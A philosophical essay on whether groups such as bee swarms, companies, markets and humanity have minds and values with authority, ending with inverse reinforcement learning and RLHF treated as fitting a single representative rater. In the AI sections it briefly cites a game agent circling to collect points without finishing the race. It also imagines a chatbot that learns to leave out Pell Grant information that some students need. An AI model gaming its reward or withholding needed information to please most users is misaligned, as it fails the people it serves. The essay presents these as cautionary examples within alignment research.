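Researchers know a good deal about how bees, for example, choose a new home as a group. In spring, several thousand workers leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby for a few days while several hundred scouts search for a site. A scout that finds a promising one returns and performs a waggle dance that directs other scouts there. No bee is in charge, but once enough scouts support one site, they make a piping sound that prompts the rest to prepare for flight.

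A swarm might get stuck choosing between two equally good sites. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, studied how bees avoid this. They took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nesting holes and put out two identical boxes. They put pink paint on scouts that visited one box and yellow paint on scouts that visited the other.

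Scouts often butted their heads against dancers while producing a brief vibration, known as a stop signal. One signal seldom ended a dance immediately, but dancers were more likely to quit as the signals accumulated. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts that had visited their own. After the choice, the figures were 185 and 210, about as expected if scouts signaled to dancers regardless of which box the dancers were promoting. In two other swarms with only one box to consider, 26% of dancers received stop signals before the decision, compared with 66% when there were two boxes.

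A simple calculation shows why it matters that scouts target their rivals. Suppose 60 scouts support box A and 40 support box B. The number of A's dancers that B's scouts silence depends on how often the two sides meet, and so does the number of B's dancers that A's scouts silence. Each side therefore loses the same number, say 25. That leaves 35 scouts for A and 15 for B. If the 50 silenced scouts then follow the remaining dancers in proportion to their numbers, 35 join A and 15 join B:

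| | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 |
| After the stop signals | 35 | 15 |
| After the silenced scouts follow new dances | 70 | 30 |

A's lead has doubled from 20 to 40. If scouts had instead silenced dancers indiscriminately, A would have lost 30 and B 20, and the same recruitment would have brought the numbers back to 60 and 40. Scouts also find boxes on their own and are equally likely to find either one, which pulls the numbers toward a tie. In the researchers' mathematical model, the swarm therefore stays deadlocked if stop signals are indiscriminate or too rare. Above a critical rate of targeted signals, the model predicts that the swarm will settle on one of two equal boxes at random, or on the better box if the difference is large enough.

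An observer who takes the intentional stance could predict that a swarm will take the better of two boxes. The stance is less helpful when the boxes are identical, because it gives no reason to expect a choice. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict that the swarm will choose, and that it would get stuck if its scouts rarely used stop signals.

The swarm is an awkward case for Huebner's criterion about simple rules, because he counts honeybee colonies as cognitive systems although each bee does fairly simple things. In a related study of foraging, *Hive Minded* reports that the bees that sent stop signals probably didn't know individually that the quality of the food had changed. Huebner can say that a swarm differs from a traffic jam because its scouts collect evidence about particular sites and compete on the basis of that evidence to settle where everyone goes. A shoal of golden shiners,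 a small fish, is harder to classify. It can find shade because its members slow down in the dark and follow their neighbors, though each fish senses only the light where it is. Neurons also follow fairly simple rules, so having simple parts can't by itself disqualify a group.

### Measuring the intelligence of a group

Some psychologists have looked for group minds by giving groups something like an intelligence test. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor usually accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in their scores. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor in groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources. One factor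 accounted for 43% of the variation between groups, and the next largest factor accounted for 18%. In a second study of 152 groups with two to five members, the figures were 44% and 20%.

The groups in the first study also played checkers against a computer. How well they played correlated at 0.52 with their scores on the general factor and at 0.18 with their members' average intelligence, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. Across both studies, groups tended to score higher on the factor if their members were better at reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes (a correlation of 0.26), and lower if a few people did most of the talking (a correlation of −0.41 with the variance in speaking turns).

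In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl, Kim and colleagues combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor. How members worked together predicted this factor best, followed by individual skill and group composition.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalyzed six samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. They also suspected that some participants hadn't tried. A group that makes no effort will do badly on everything, which makes performance on different tasks look more closely related than it is. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data didn't support this explanation.

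Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined results from 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the group factor and performance on other tasks (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), which means that the factor accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. The corresponding correlation for members' individual intelligence was only 0.06, but *High-performing teams* warns that this estimate is unreliable because it comes from just five samples. Earlier meta-analyses had put it at about 0.28, so it isn't clear that the group factor predicts performance any better than members' own intelligence does. Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalyzed the data from the 22 studies and found that a hierarchical model with three factors fit well. They interpret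 these factors as collective memory, attention and reasoning.

Even an undisputed general factor wouldn't show that groups have minds. Cars that accelerate quickly also tend to have high top speeds, so a statistician could extract a general factor of car performance. A general factor of group performance describes how groups differ from one another, whereas Huebner asks what goes on inside each group. The importance of turn-taking does suggest that a group's performance depends on how information passes between its members. But the evidence comes from small groups that researchers gave a shared task, so we can learn little from it about crowds or countries.

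### Rupert's objection

The philosopher Robert Rupert thinks cognitive scientists have no need for group minds. In *Against Group Cognitive States*, he holds that if groups have mental states, those states must help to cause and explain something. He imagines that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system and hires someone called Sally. Committee members vote to hire her, someone sends her a letter, and others arrange her pay and give her an office key. Rupert argues that once we know what each of them thought and did, and what documents and equipment they used, adding an intention that belongs to Microsoft explains nothing more.

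Huebner and others reply that the same reasoning would get rid of individual minds in favor of neurons. A similar reply can be made to Backes. Rupert answers that explanations in terms of neurons and of beliefs belong to different sciences. Psychologists posit beliefs because they reveal patterns that would look disordered in a description of neurons. Once psychologists accept beliefs, they shouldn't posit more of them than they need, and the beliefs of Microsoft's employees already explain what the company does. He adds that each of us has first-person evidence that individual minds exist.

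Rupert discusses foraging animals that appear to solve a problem as a group. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, roughly 80% of the animals often end up at the first site, as if the group had worked out how to use the food efficiently. But a single great tit also divides its visits in proportion to the food it has found at each site, so adding up the behavior of 100 birds is enough to explain the pattern.

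The swarm's choice can't be explained so simply. The comparison between the boxes happens through competition among scouts, and a scout can contribute to it without having compared the boxes herself. Rupert could still say that the bees' individual abilities and signals fully explain the choice, and he would be right that this explanation leaves out no cause. The remaining disagreement is whether a process that compares options and controls behavior counts as cognition when its parts have minds, or something like minds, of their own. Rupert leaves this possibility open and says only that defenders of group minds haven't yet met their burden of proof.

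His view is less damaging to interpretivism than it may seem. He allows that "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" might be true even if Microsoft has no state that is an intention, just as it can be true that the average American family has 3.14 members although no family does. An interpretivist can accept that no such inner state exists, because she never thought the sentence was about one. But she still has to show that ascribing the intention to Microsoft lets us predict more than a summary of what the employees think would.

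### Whether the United States is conscious

Rupert leaves consciousness out of his argument because he thinks it would make the case against groups too easy. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that case may be harder to make than it looks. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, starts from the claim that materialists, who hold that minds are entirely physical, should accept that rabbits are conscious, and so are aliens that behave much as we do, however strange their bodies. He then argues that anyone who accepts that such aliens are conscious should also accept that a being can be conscious when its parts are spread out in space. The United States, with its people as parts, processes a great deal of information, pursues goals, keeps track of its own condition and issues reports about itself. He concludes that it seems to meet every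 standard that materialists plausibly use.

Schwitzgebel leaves open whether to accept this conclusion or to take it as a reason to doubt materialism. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposed a way for materialists to avoid the conclusion. Schwitzgebel replied that Kammerer's principle was ad hoc, might not exclude actual groups, and made a group's consciousness depend oddly on details of its members' internal workings.

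A country could have beliefs without being conscious, since neither the interpretivist nor the functionalist account of belief requires a believer to feel anything. Something might also be conscious and have hardly any beliefs, as is perhaps true of a newborn baby. So evidence that Ford believes gas prices will rise wouldn't show that Ford can suffer, and showing that Ford feels nothing wouldn't refute Tollefsen's view that organizations can have beliefs.

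### A crowd, a price system and humanity

The tests disagree most about small, well-understood groups:

| | Dennett's test | Tollefsen's conditions | Huebner's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee swarm | Probably passes | Fails | Passes |
| Three-person board | Probably passes | Passes | Fails |
| Crowd at the gate | Probably fails | Fails | Fails |
| Price system | Passes in part | Fails | Probably fails |
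| Humanity | Probably fails | Fails | Fails |

The swarm fails Tollefsen's conditions because it can't discuss its reasons, and the board fails Huebner's because each member can do what the board does.

The crowd outside the stadium fails Huebner's rules for much the same reason. It does nothing in response to the green light that a fan couldn't do alone. A crowd trying to get through a narrow exit is more like a traffic jam. *Distributed Cognition and Extended Mind Theory* (2014) points out that drivers can think flexibly about their routes and still produce patterns much like those of social insects, because other cars and the road limit what they can do. A crowd of intelligent people therefore doesn't necessarily behave intelligently.

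A price system is a better candidate for information processing. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine use less copper. Prices carry information between people who specialize in mining, trading or manufacturing. As with the market of Kelly bettors that behaves like a Bayesian, the system's response can be more sophisticated than anything its participants work out. But each manufacturer is responding to his own costs, and nothing uses the price to pursue a goal of the whole system, whereas the competition between scouts in a swarm settles where all the bees will live. An interpretivist may be satisfied that a price behaves like a belief in some respects, but Huebner would also need to find goal-directed behavior that the price helps to control.

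Humanity has many specialized parts, including laboratories, newspapers, parliaments and armies, and some of them constantly exchange information, but they aren't integrated enough for the results to guide what people do together. A climate scientist's measurements may lead one government to close its coal plants and have no effect on another. Scientific findings did guide a common response under the Montreal Protocol, but the best candidate for a collective mind in that process, if there was one, would be the network of scientific panels and government delegations that worked on the treaty, and most of humanity was not part of that network.

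## Whether a collective's inferred values give anyone a reason to act

Suppose we could best predict what humanity does by saying that it wants cheap energy. An interpretivist would conclude that humanity really wants it. Billions of people want to heat their homes for less, and their desire already gives an engineer a reason to help provide cheap energy. It is much less clear that a desire belonging to humanity itself would give her a further reason.

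### An argument against normative authority

A critic can argue that it wouldn't, and that the same goes for any goal that an observer infers in this way:

1. An observer has good grounds for ascribing a goal to a collective if the ascription predicts the collective's behavior well enough.
2. The ascription could predict just as well if no member endorsed the goal, benefited from it or had a claim to it.
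3. A reason to promote a goal comes from someone's good, endorsement or claim.
4. Therefore, the grounds for ascribing a goal to a collective don't by themselves give anyone a reason to promote it.

Suppose two collectives behave in exactly the same way, but the members of one would benefit if it reached its goal, while nobody would benefit if the other did. An observer has the same grounds for ascribing the goal to each, but people have a reason to help only the first, so that reason must come from something other than the ascription. Similarly, the opponent of Dennett's chess computer can predict its moves very well by assuming that it wants checkmate, but this gives him no reason to let it win.

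The conclusion leaves room for other reasons to promote a collective's goal. The goal has borrowed authority if the reason to promote it comes from particular people's good, endorsement or claims. A guardian who asks for money for a child's school fees has borrowed authority in this sense, because the reason to pay comes from the child's needs. A collective's goal has authority of its own if some reason to promote it would remain after we had taken everyone's good, endorsement and claims into account, and it has no authority if neither condition holds.

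The argument also has a gap. The second premise covers only members, while the word "someone" in the third might include the collective itself. If a company or a market had a good of its own, that could give people a reason to promote its goals even if no member benefited. Anyone who relies on this possibility has to show that the collective has such a good, which successful predictions don't show.

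### A representative whom nobody agrees with

Good evidence for the second premise comes from economics. In a lecture at MIT, Townsend (2020) distinguished two kinds of representative consumer. A positive representative consumer only has to match a population's total purchases, while a normative one also ranks situations in a way that respects the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off.

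A population can have a positive representative even if its choices tell us little about how people are faring. Under Gorman's condition, everyone spends an extra dollar in the same way. If the government takes $1,000 from each poor family and gives the money to rich ones, total purchases stay the same, so the representative is as well off as before. Townsend points out that the poor families are still worse off.

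Kirman explains that a representative consumer may even prefer one situation when every member of the society prefers another, and he considers it illegitimate to infer the society's preferences from the representative's. The economist Michael Jerison gave the first numerical example in 1984. The disagreement in it was tiny, but he constructed a much larger one in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (1997).

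Two people with equal incomes buy two goods, and the price of one good doubles. Each person would need 75% more income to be as well off as before, but their representative would need only 12% more. What happens therefore depends on how much their incomes rise along with the price:

| Rise in both incomes | Both members | Representative |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Worse off | Worse off |
| 40% | Worse off | Better off |
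| 80% | Better off | Better off |

If a government raised incomes by 40% because the representative consumer preferred it, both of the actual people would be worse off. Yet the representative consumer's choices match their total purchases at all prices and incomes, so an observer could use the model to predict those purchases without error.

To see how this can happen, suppose the price rises in small steps. At each step, the representative needs extra income equal to the price increase multiplied by the amount it buys. The two members have different tastes, so payments that are right for the representative soon leave one of them slightly short. In Jerison's example, people buy much less of the good once they are even slightly worse off than at the start. Further price increases then seem to cost the representative little, so the payments fall further behind what the members need.

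Jerison doesn't conclude that economists should give up representative consumers. His example needs unusual tastes, and there are limits to how far a representative's preferences can conflict with everyone's. Consider a group with $100 whose representative always spends half its money on coffee and half on tea. When each costs $1, the group buys 50 units of each. If the price of coffee doubles, the same basket costs $150. If the group's income rises above $150, at least one member must be able to afford everything she bought before and have money left over, so the members can't all be worse off. By similar reasoning, they can't all be better off if the group's income is below about $133. The representative would need about $141 to be as well off as before, so its preferences can conflict with every member's only if the group's income is between about $133 and $150.

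Jerison also considered a model by the economist Robert Lucas, in which the representative would give up 42% of its initial consumption to raise the growth rate from 3% to 6%. In the examples that Jerison built around such models, the income the members needed differed from what the representative needed by less than 3.4%, which gives little support to the suspicion that none of the people represented would make that sacrifice. Economists who use these models to judge policies may therefore often be roughly right about cases in which all the members agree.

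If a representative consumer's preferences give anyone a reason to act, it is because they reflect what is good for the members. Jerison cites a proof that a representative's preferences can be read as a measure of social welfare if and only if the representative prefers one situation to another whenever all the members do. A representative that measures welfare in this way, called normative, therefore gets its authority from the members' good. A positive representative, which only has to match what the population buys, may have no such authority. *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) shows that a population can buy what a single consumer would buy even though no standard of social welfare would favor its distribution of income. The existence of a representative therefore doesn't show that a society distributes its income in the way it thinks best.

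### The desires a system ought to have

Interpretivists might object that they don't infer desires from behavior alone. Dennett tells the observer to ascribe the desires a system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. If "ought" expresses a value judgment, anyone who ascribes a desire seems to have already approved of it.

In Dennett's sense, what a system ought to want depends on its own situation, and an observer can work that out without any sympathy for it. Dennett notes that the intentional stance helps people design better animal traps, because they can reason about what the animal knows, likes and tries to avoid. Someone who baits a mousetrap with peanut butter has correctly judged what a mouse ought to want, and uses that judgment to kill it.

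The rule is also only a starting point, because Dennett lets observers ascribe strange and harmful desires as long as they can tell a special story about where the desires came from. An observer might begin by assuming that humanity wants to survive and prosper. If humanity keeps behaving as though it wanted something else, she can change the ascription to fit, and it then describes what humanity tends to do, good or bad. Or she can keep the ascription because survival and prosperity would be good for people. People may well then have a reason to promote them, but the reason comes from her judgment about what is good for people, which she could have made without interpreting humanity.

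The most basic desires on Dennett's list, such as those for food, comfort and the absence of pain, seem to give others a reason to help because hunger and pain are bad for the creature that has them. Markets don't get hungry, and nobody has shown that they can be in pain, so this reason may not apply to them.

### Dworkin's personified community

Lawyers ascribe principles to whole communities and treat those principles as binding. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that judges should treat the community as if it were a person committed to a coherent set of principles. One of his main examples is the English case of Mrs. McLoughlin, who heard of her family's car accident about two hours after it happened. At the hospital, she learned that her daughter was dead and saw her husband and other children badly hurt. Courts had already compensated people who suffered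 nervous shock at the scene of an accident or soon afterwards. The judges had to decide whether the principle behind those decisions also covered her.

In what Dworkin called constructive interpretation, a judge looks for principles that fit most of the community's past decisions. If several sets fit well enough, she chooses the one that gives those decisions the best moral justification. If the chosen principles cover Mrs. McLoughlin's case, the court must award her compensation, even if no earlier judge stated them. Such a principle looks like a value that an observer infers from a community's behavior and that gives people a reason to act.

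However, the principle doesn't get its authority from predicting what courts do. Suppose the earlier judges had mostly awarded money to well-dressed plaintiffs. "Courts favor the well dressed" might then predict their decisions better than any principle about foreseeable harm. An interpretivist would have grounds for ascribing that preference to the courts, but Dworkin's judge would refuse to treat it as one of the community's principles.

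The reason to compensate Mrs. McLoughlin comes from her claim to have the courts apply the same principles to her as to everyone else. Dworkin's account is therefore compatible with the third premise and supports borrowed authority. He did not think the community was a separate being with a mind beyond what its people think and do.

The account also has a limited scope. Dworkin had in mind political communities with legislatures and courts, whose members owe one another equal concern. Even for these communities, he demanded consistency about people's rights more than about collective goals. He thought a government that subsidizes one industry this year needn't subsidize a similar one next year. So he wouldn't necessarily say that a country was betraying its principles if it spent much more to prevent a death from pollution than to prevent one on the roads.

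### Customs that have lasted

Conservative thinkers have offered a different reason to respect values that nobody chose. Edmund Burke, who attacked the French Revolution in 1790, thought that each person's reason is limited and that people do better to draw on what many generations have learned. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in the twentieth century that some rules spread because groups that followed them did well, though nobody knew why the rules worked. If Burke and Hayek are right, the survival of a practice is evidence that it serves people. On Henrich's account of bitter cassava, a mother had a good reason to keep the two-day wait even before anyone had heard of cyanide.

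Bayes's rule shows how strong this evidence is:

odds that it serves people, given that it lasted = prior odds × P(lasts | serves people) / P(lasts | harms people)

Suppose that new practices are as likely to harm people as to help them, and that 60% of the useful ones last for centuries but only 20% of the harmful ones do. A practice that has lasted is three times as likely to be useful as harmful. But if harmful practices last as often as useful ones, a practice's age is not evidence for or against keeping it.

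Harmful practices can last a long time when the people who suffer from them can't change them. For centuries, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, which left the girls in pain and often disabled. Parents feared that a daughter with unbound feet would not find a good husband, so it was risky for a family to stop alone. The custom's long survival therefore did not show that it was good for girls. Survival is better evidence that a practice is good when the people who bear its burdens are free to drop it and can see how others manage without it.

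According to this argument, we have reason to keep a custom because it probably does people good. That reason holds whether or not we ascribe a goal to the society. Hayek himself denied that an order nobody designed, such as a market, has a purpose of its own.

### What a person's choices leave open

An interpretivist might object that the argument against collective values would also imply that individuals' desires give no one a reason to act. Observers infer those desires from behavior too, and people usually have some reason to care about what others want. But economists and philosophers have shown that a person's choices don't settle what is good for her either.

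The economist Amartya Sen argued in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools" that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even when it leaves them worse off. A woman might leave a well-paid job because her employer sells weapons to a dictator. An observer can correctly say that she prefers her new job, but it doesn't follow that she is better off in it. Politeness can mislead an observer in the same way. In another of Sen's examples, a guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, though she would have liked to eat it.

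The philosopher Daniel Hausman points out that choices also depend on what people believe. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice doesn't show that he would rather die than live with her. Hausman thinks people's preferences are good evidence of what benefits them only if they are well informed, judge well and are considering their own interests.

So even for individuals, an ascription doesn't give others a reason to help just because it predicts well. Individuals also have lives that can go better or worse for them. The woman who changed jobs can explain why she did it and correct an observer who misunderstands her. She also has a claim to make many decisions for herself, including some that turn out badly. The 10,000 shoppers who buy coffee and tea at random also have lives that can go well or badly. But if a government ignored the preference that an economist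 ascribes to them as a body, none of the shoppers could complain that it had ignored what they wanted.

### What people owe to organizations

An organization seems to have a better case for authority of its own, because it can announce what it wants and hold people to their promises. List and Pettit argue that some organized groups are agents and can deserve blame for what they do, but they don't think this gives groups the same moral standing as people. Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, traces this position to their assumptions that things are good only if they are good for humans or other sentient beings, and that groups aren't sentient. *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012) reports that List and Pettit still think people ought to give groups legal rights and responsibilities. On their view, a company might have a right to own property because this helps the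 people who deal with it, so its authority comes from those people's interests.

Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, imagine Goldman Sachs demanding the right to vote and Standard Oil pleading that breaking it up would violate its right to life. If rational agency were enough for full moral standing, both companies would have a strong case. That result is strange, so an interpretivist who thinks organizations are agents has a reason not to base moral standing on agency alone.

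Yet people seem to owe organizations some things. Lovett and Riedener describe a lawyer whose parents died when she was young and who had a wonderful childhood in an orphanage. Years later, the orphanage runs short of money and asks for help. She seems to owe it something, even if everyone who looked after her has left. Sending flowers to her old teachers would be kind, but it wouldn't meet that obligation. So it is too simple to treat everything she seems to owe the orphanage as something she owes to the individuals who helped her.

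Lovett and Riedener suggest that people have an interest in taking part in groups that act successfully. Outsiders respect that interest by keeping their promises to organizations and showing them gratitude, as if the organizations themselves had claims, but Lovett and Riedener think the real claims belong to the members. They apply the same idea to states, and conclude that it undermines the political obligations of people in autocracies but not those of citizens in democracies.

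Their view gives organizations borrowed authority, but it is hard to extend to loose collectives. A trader who sells shares isn't trying to help the market form an accurate expectation, so nobody thwarts a joint project by ignoring what the market "wants". People may take pride in humanity's eradication of smallpox, but the health workers and governments involved knew they were pursuing that goal. Their interest in succeeding doesn't extend to every goal an observer might infer from what humanity does.

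Collins goes further and argues that groups can have a few rights whose justification doesn't depend on anyone else's rights or interests. The argument starts from blame. A complex machine can meet the usual interpretivist and functionalist tests for agency, and can even judge what it should do. But blaming today's machines would be a mistake, because blame is partly meant to make its target feel remorse, and they can't feel anything. So if groups can deserve blame, they must have something like sentience, which Collins thinks they acquire from their members. That removes the usual reason for denying groups rights of their own.

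Collins also criticizes List and Pettit's suggestion that individuals should decide what rights groups have because individuals create groups. Parents create their children, but it doesn't follow that only the parents' views matter in deciding what rights the children have.

A critic could reply that when a company's employees feel remorse, the feeling belongs to them and not to the company. But even if Collins is right, groups have authority of their own because of what they can feel through their members, not because observers can predict what they will do. The argument also concerns groups that can deserve blame, so extending it to a market would require showing that the market can deserve blame and that it feels something when its traders do.

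## Inferring AI objectives from the behavior of a population

Some designers of AI systems propose that a system learn its goals by inferring people's values from their behavior, so that nobody would have to write the goals by hand. Handwritten goals often go wrong. For example, researchers trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, and it learned to circle endlessly, collecting points without finishing the race.

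### Solving for the reward

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from behavior to the reward function that would make that behavior rational. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000. Hendren's inverse-optimum weights apply the same idea to a tax system.

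Inverse reinforcement learning is closely related to the intentional stance, since both infer what an agent wants by assuming that she acts rationally. Dennett's observer also has to infer what the agent believes, while the simplest versions of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the agent knows how her actions affect the world.

Because people make mistakes, researchers usually assume that they are only noisily rational. In the most common model, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticize, the probability that someone chooses *a* over *b* is

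1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(a) − U(b)))),

where *U* is how much she values each option and β is how reliably she picks the better one. If a commuter takes the train on 73% of days and the bus on the rest, and β is 1, the train is worth one unit more to her than the bus. If β is 2, the same record implies a gap of only half a unit.

This model allows for random slips but not for mistakes that people repeat. If a smoker tries to quit every January and fails every February, the model implies that she wants to smoke. To avoid this conclusion, an observer would have to learn how she goes wrong as well as what she wants.

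### Three fits to one behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into behavior. They ask whether an observer could learn both at once. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further evidence could not help.

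Suppose Nora always takes the train. At least three descriptions fit:

| Reward | Planner | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Train 1, bus 0 | Chooses the option with the most reward | Train |
| Train −1, bus 0 | Chooses the option with the least reward | Train |
| Always 0 | Takes the train whatever the rewards are | Train |

The first describes a rational agent, the second an anti-rational agent with the opposite reward, and the third a fixed habit with no goal. They predict Nora's behavior equally well but imply different actions for an AI system meant to help her. The system should buy her a train pass if the first is correct and get her onto the bus if the second is, but it has no reason to do either if the third is.

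Simplicity does little to show which description is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The first and second descriptions are about equally simple, because flipping two signs turns one into the other. All three are close to the simplest possible, because any description that fits must contain enough information to reproduce Nora's behavior, and a short program can build each of these three from a record of that behavior.

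A realistic description would probably be longer, because it would have to specify her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that no realistic account of a person comes close to the minimum length. If they are right, a preference for simplicity favors the wrong answers. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer was the shortest.

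The result is a problem for any interpretivist who hoped that prediction and brevity would be enough to determine what someone wants. Dennett's observer also assumes from the start that people are rational and want things like food and comfort. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of them, because people often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes even though they can't infer those wishes and mistakes from behavior alone.

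Looking inside an agent can also help show what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, he seems very confident, and she stays in. She may want to win his money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Her decision fits both explanations, but if she were a computer program, her code would show whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's manner.

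### From a commuter to a population

The same three explanations can fit a population's behavior. An observer could say that humanity wants cheap energy and pursues it sensibly, that it wants expensive energy and reliably acts against that goal, or that it has no goal and its behavior is the total of what people do. All three can predict that people will build more solar panels when their price falls.

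The second sounds absurd only because we know that individuals like to heat their homes for less. We have no separate knowledge of what humanity ought to want. The third is also far more plausible for humanity than for Nora. She presumably has some reason for taking the train, whereas Dina and Eli's combined shopping didn't follow from any goal they had as a pair.

A designer could rule out the second fit by assuming that a population's goals are good for its members, but the AI system's target would then depend partly on her own judgment of what is good for them. She could instead look inside the population, as with Alice's code. She would find people with their own preferences, and the markets and elections that combine their choices. She would learn about the people, but she might not find any further preference that belongs to the population.

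Armstrong later proposed a remedy for individuals, which he described in an interview with the Future of Life Institute. It involves identifying the models a person uses in her own thinking, extracting partial preferences from them, and combining these in a way that respects her preferences about her preferences. A smoker may wish she didn't want cigarettes, for example, which is a reason to give her craving less weight. The method is harder to extend to the three ministers who disagreed about the road, the school and the tax cut. None of them has to see his own preference as a mistake, so the designer needs a fair way to settle a conflict between people instead of a theory of one person's errors.

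### One reward for many raters

Chatbot developers already fit a single reward function to the judgments of many people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and say which is better. A reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

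The standard reward model uses the formula for noisy rationality, with β set to 1 and the scores in place of *U*. The formula describes one rater who sometimes makes mistakes. When raters disagree because they want different things, fitting the formula to their pooled answers treats their disagreement as one rater's mistakes. The reward model is therefore a representative agent for the raters, like the single consumer that economists fit to a country's purchases.

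Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this procedure ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The average points are:

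- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

B wins, although a majority of raters put A first. If we set A's reward at 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. They imply the following choices:

| Comparison | Raters' actual choices | Choices the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
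| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The best-fitting rewards match each response's overall win rate but mispredict the individual matchups. A wins 60% of its comparisons, and the rewards also predict an average of 60%, from predicted win rates of 42% and 78% in its two matchups. A response with a higher reward must have a higher predicted average, so the rewards rank responses in the same order as the Borda count.

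An interpretivist should be unhappy with this ascription by her own standards. The imaginary rater usually prefers B to A, while the real raters usually prefer A to B. A model with two kinds of rater, in a 60 to 40 ratio, predicts the results of all three contests exactly.

Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behavior. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give each of three responses, and training multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(10r), where *r* is that response's reward, the probability of B rises from a third to more than 95%.

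B may still be the best response, because it is nobody's last choice and the 40% may find A offensive. But the comparisons don't show how strongly anyone feels. Suppose the majority values A at 10 and B at 9, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 10. B is better on average, by 9.4 to 6. If instead the majority values B at 1 and the minority values A at 8, A is better, by 9.2 to 4.6. The rankings can be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from such comparisons, however many there are.

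An imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions illustrates the danger. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less. Most users gain a little, while some students lose information they need to afford college.

### What the choice of method decides

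Recent research has shown how much the raters' supposed preference depends on technical choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that many developers reduce the answers for each pair to a majority verdict before fitting the reward model. This step, which looks like data cleaning, changes the voting rule to one that counts how many majority contests each response wins. A wins two, B one and C none, so A comes first and the result is reversed.

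Instead of fitting a reward, Nash learning from human feedback looks for a way of responding that no alternative would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the example, it always gives A. The three ministers' majority preferences form a cycle, so the group has no ranking, and this method avoids ascribing one to it. It would choose the road, the school and the tax cut a third of the time each.

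The result of the standard method also depends on which responses the developers include. If they use four wordings of A, and raters split evenly between the wordings, each version of A averages 2.7 points and B averages 2.6, so A now wins even though no rater has changed her mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-duplicates.

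Raters may also have a reason to lie. If the majority in the example pretended to prefer C to B, the scores would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so their favorite, A, would win. Ben had the same kind of reason to misreport his view of demand when he voted on the new plant.

Real reward models face a further problem because they have to score responses that no rater has seen. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the reward must be a simple function of a response's features, the best fit can rank one response above another even though every rater prefers the second. Similarly, Jerison's representative consumer preferred a change that made both of the people it represented worse off.

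Some researchers now try to represent the disagreement among raters. Halpern and colleagues discuss fitting several reward functions whose combined choices match the proportions in the data. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes fitting a reward function for each rater, then using an explicit voting rule to choose a response. The reward functions are built from a shared set of components, so a few comparisons are enough to fit each one. Developers then have to say which voting rule they use and why. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the standard method as compressing people's disagreement, and denies that it discovers a uniquely correct reward.

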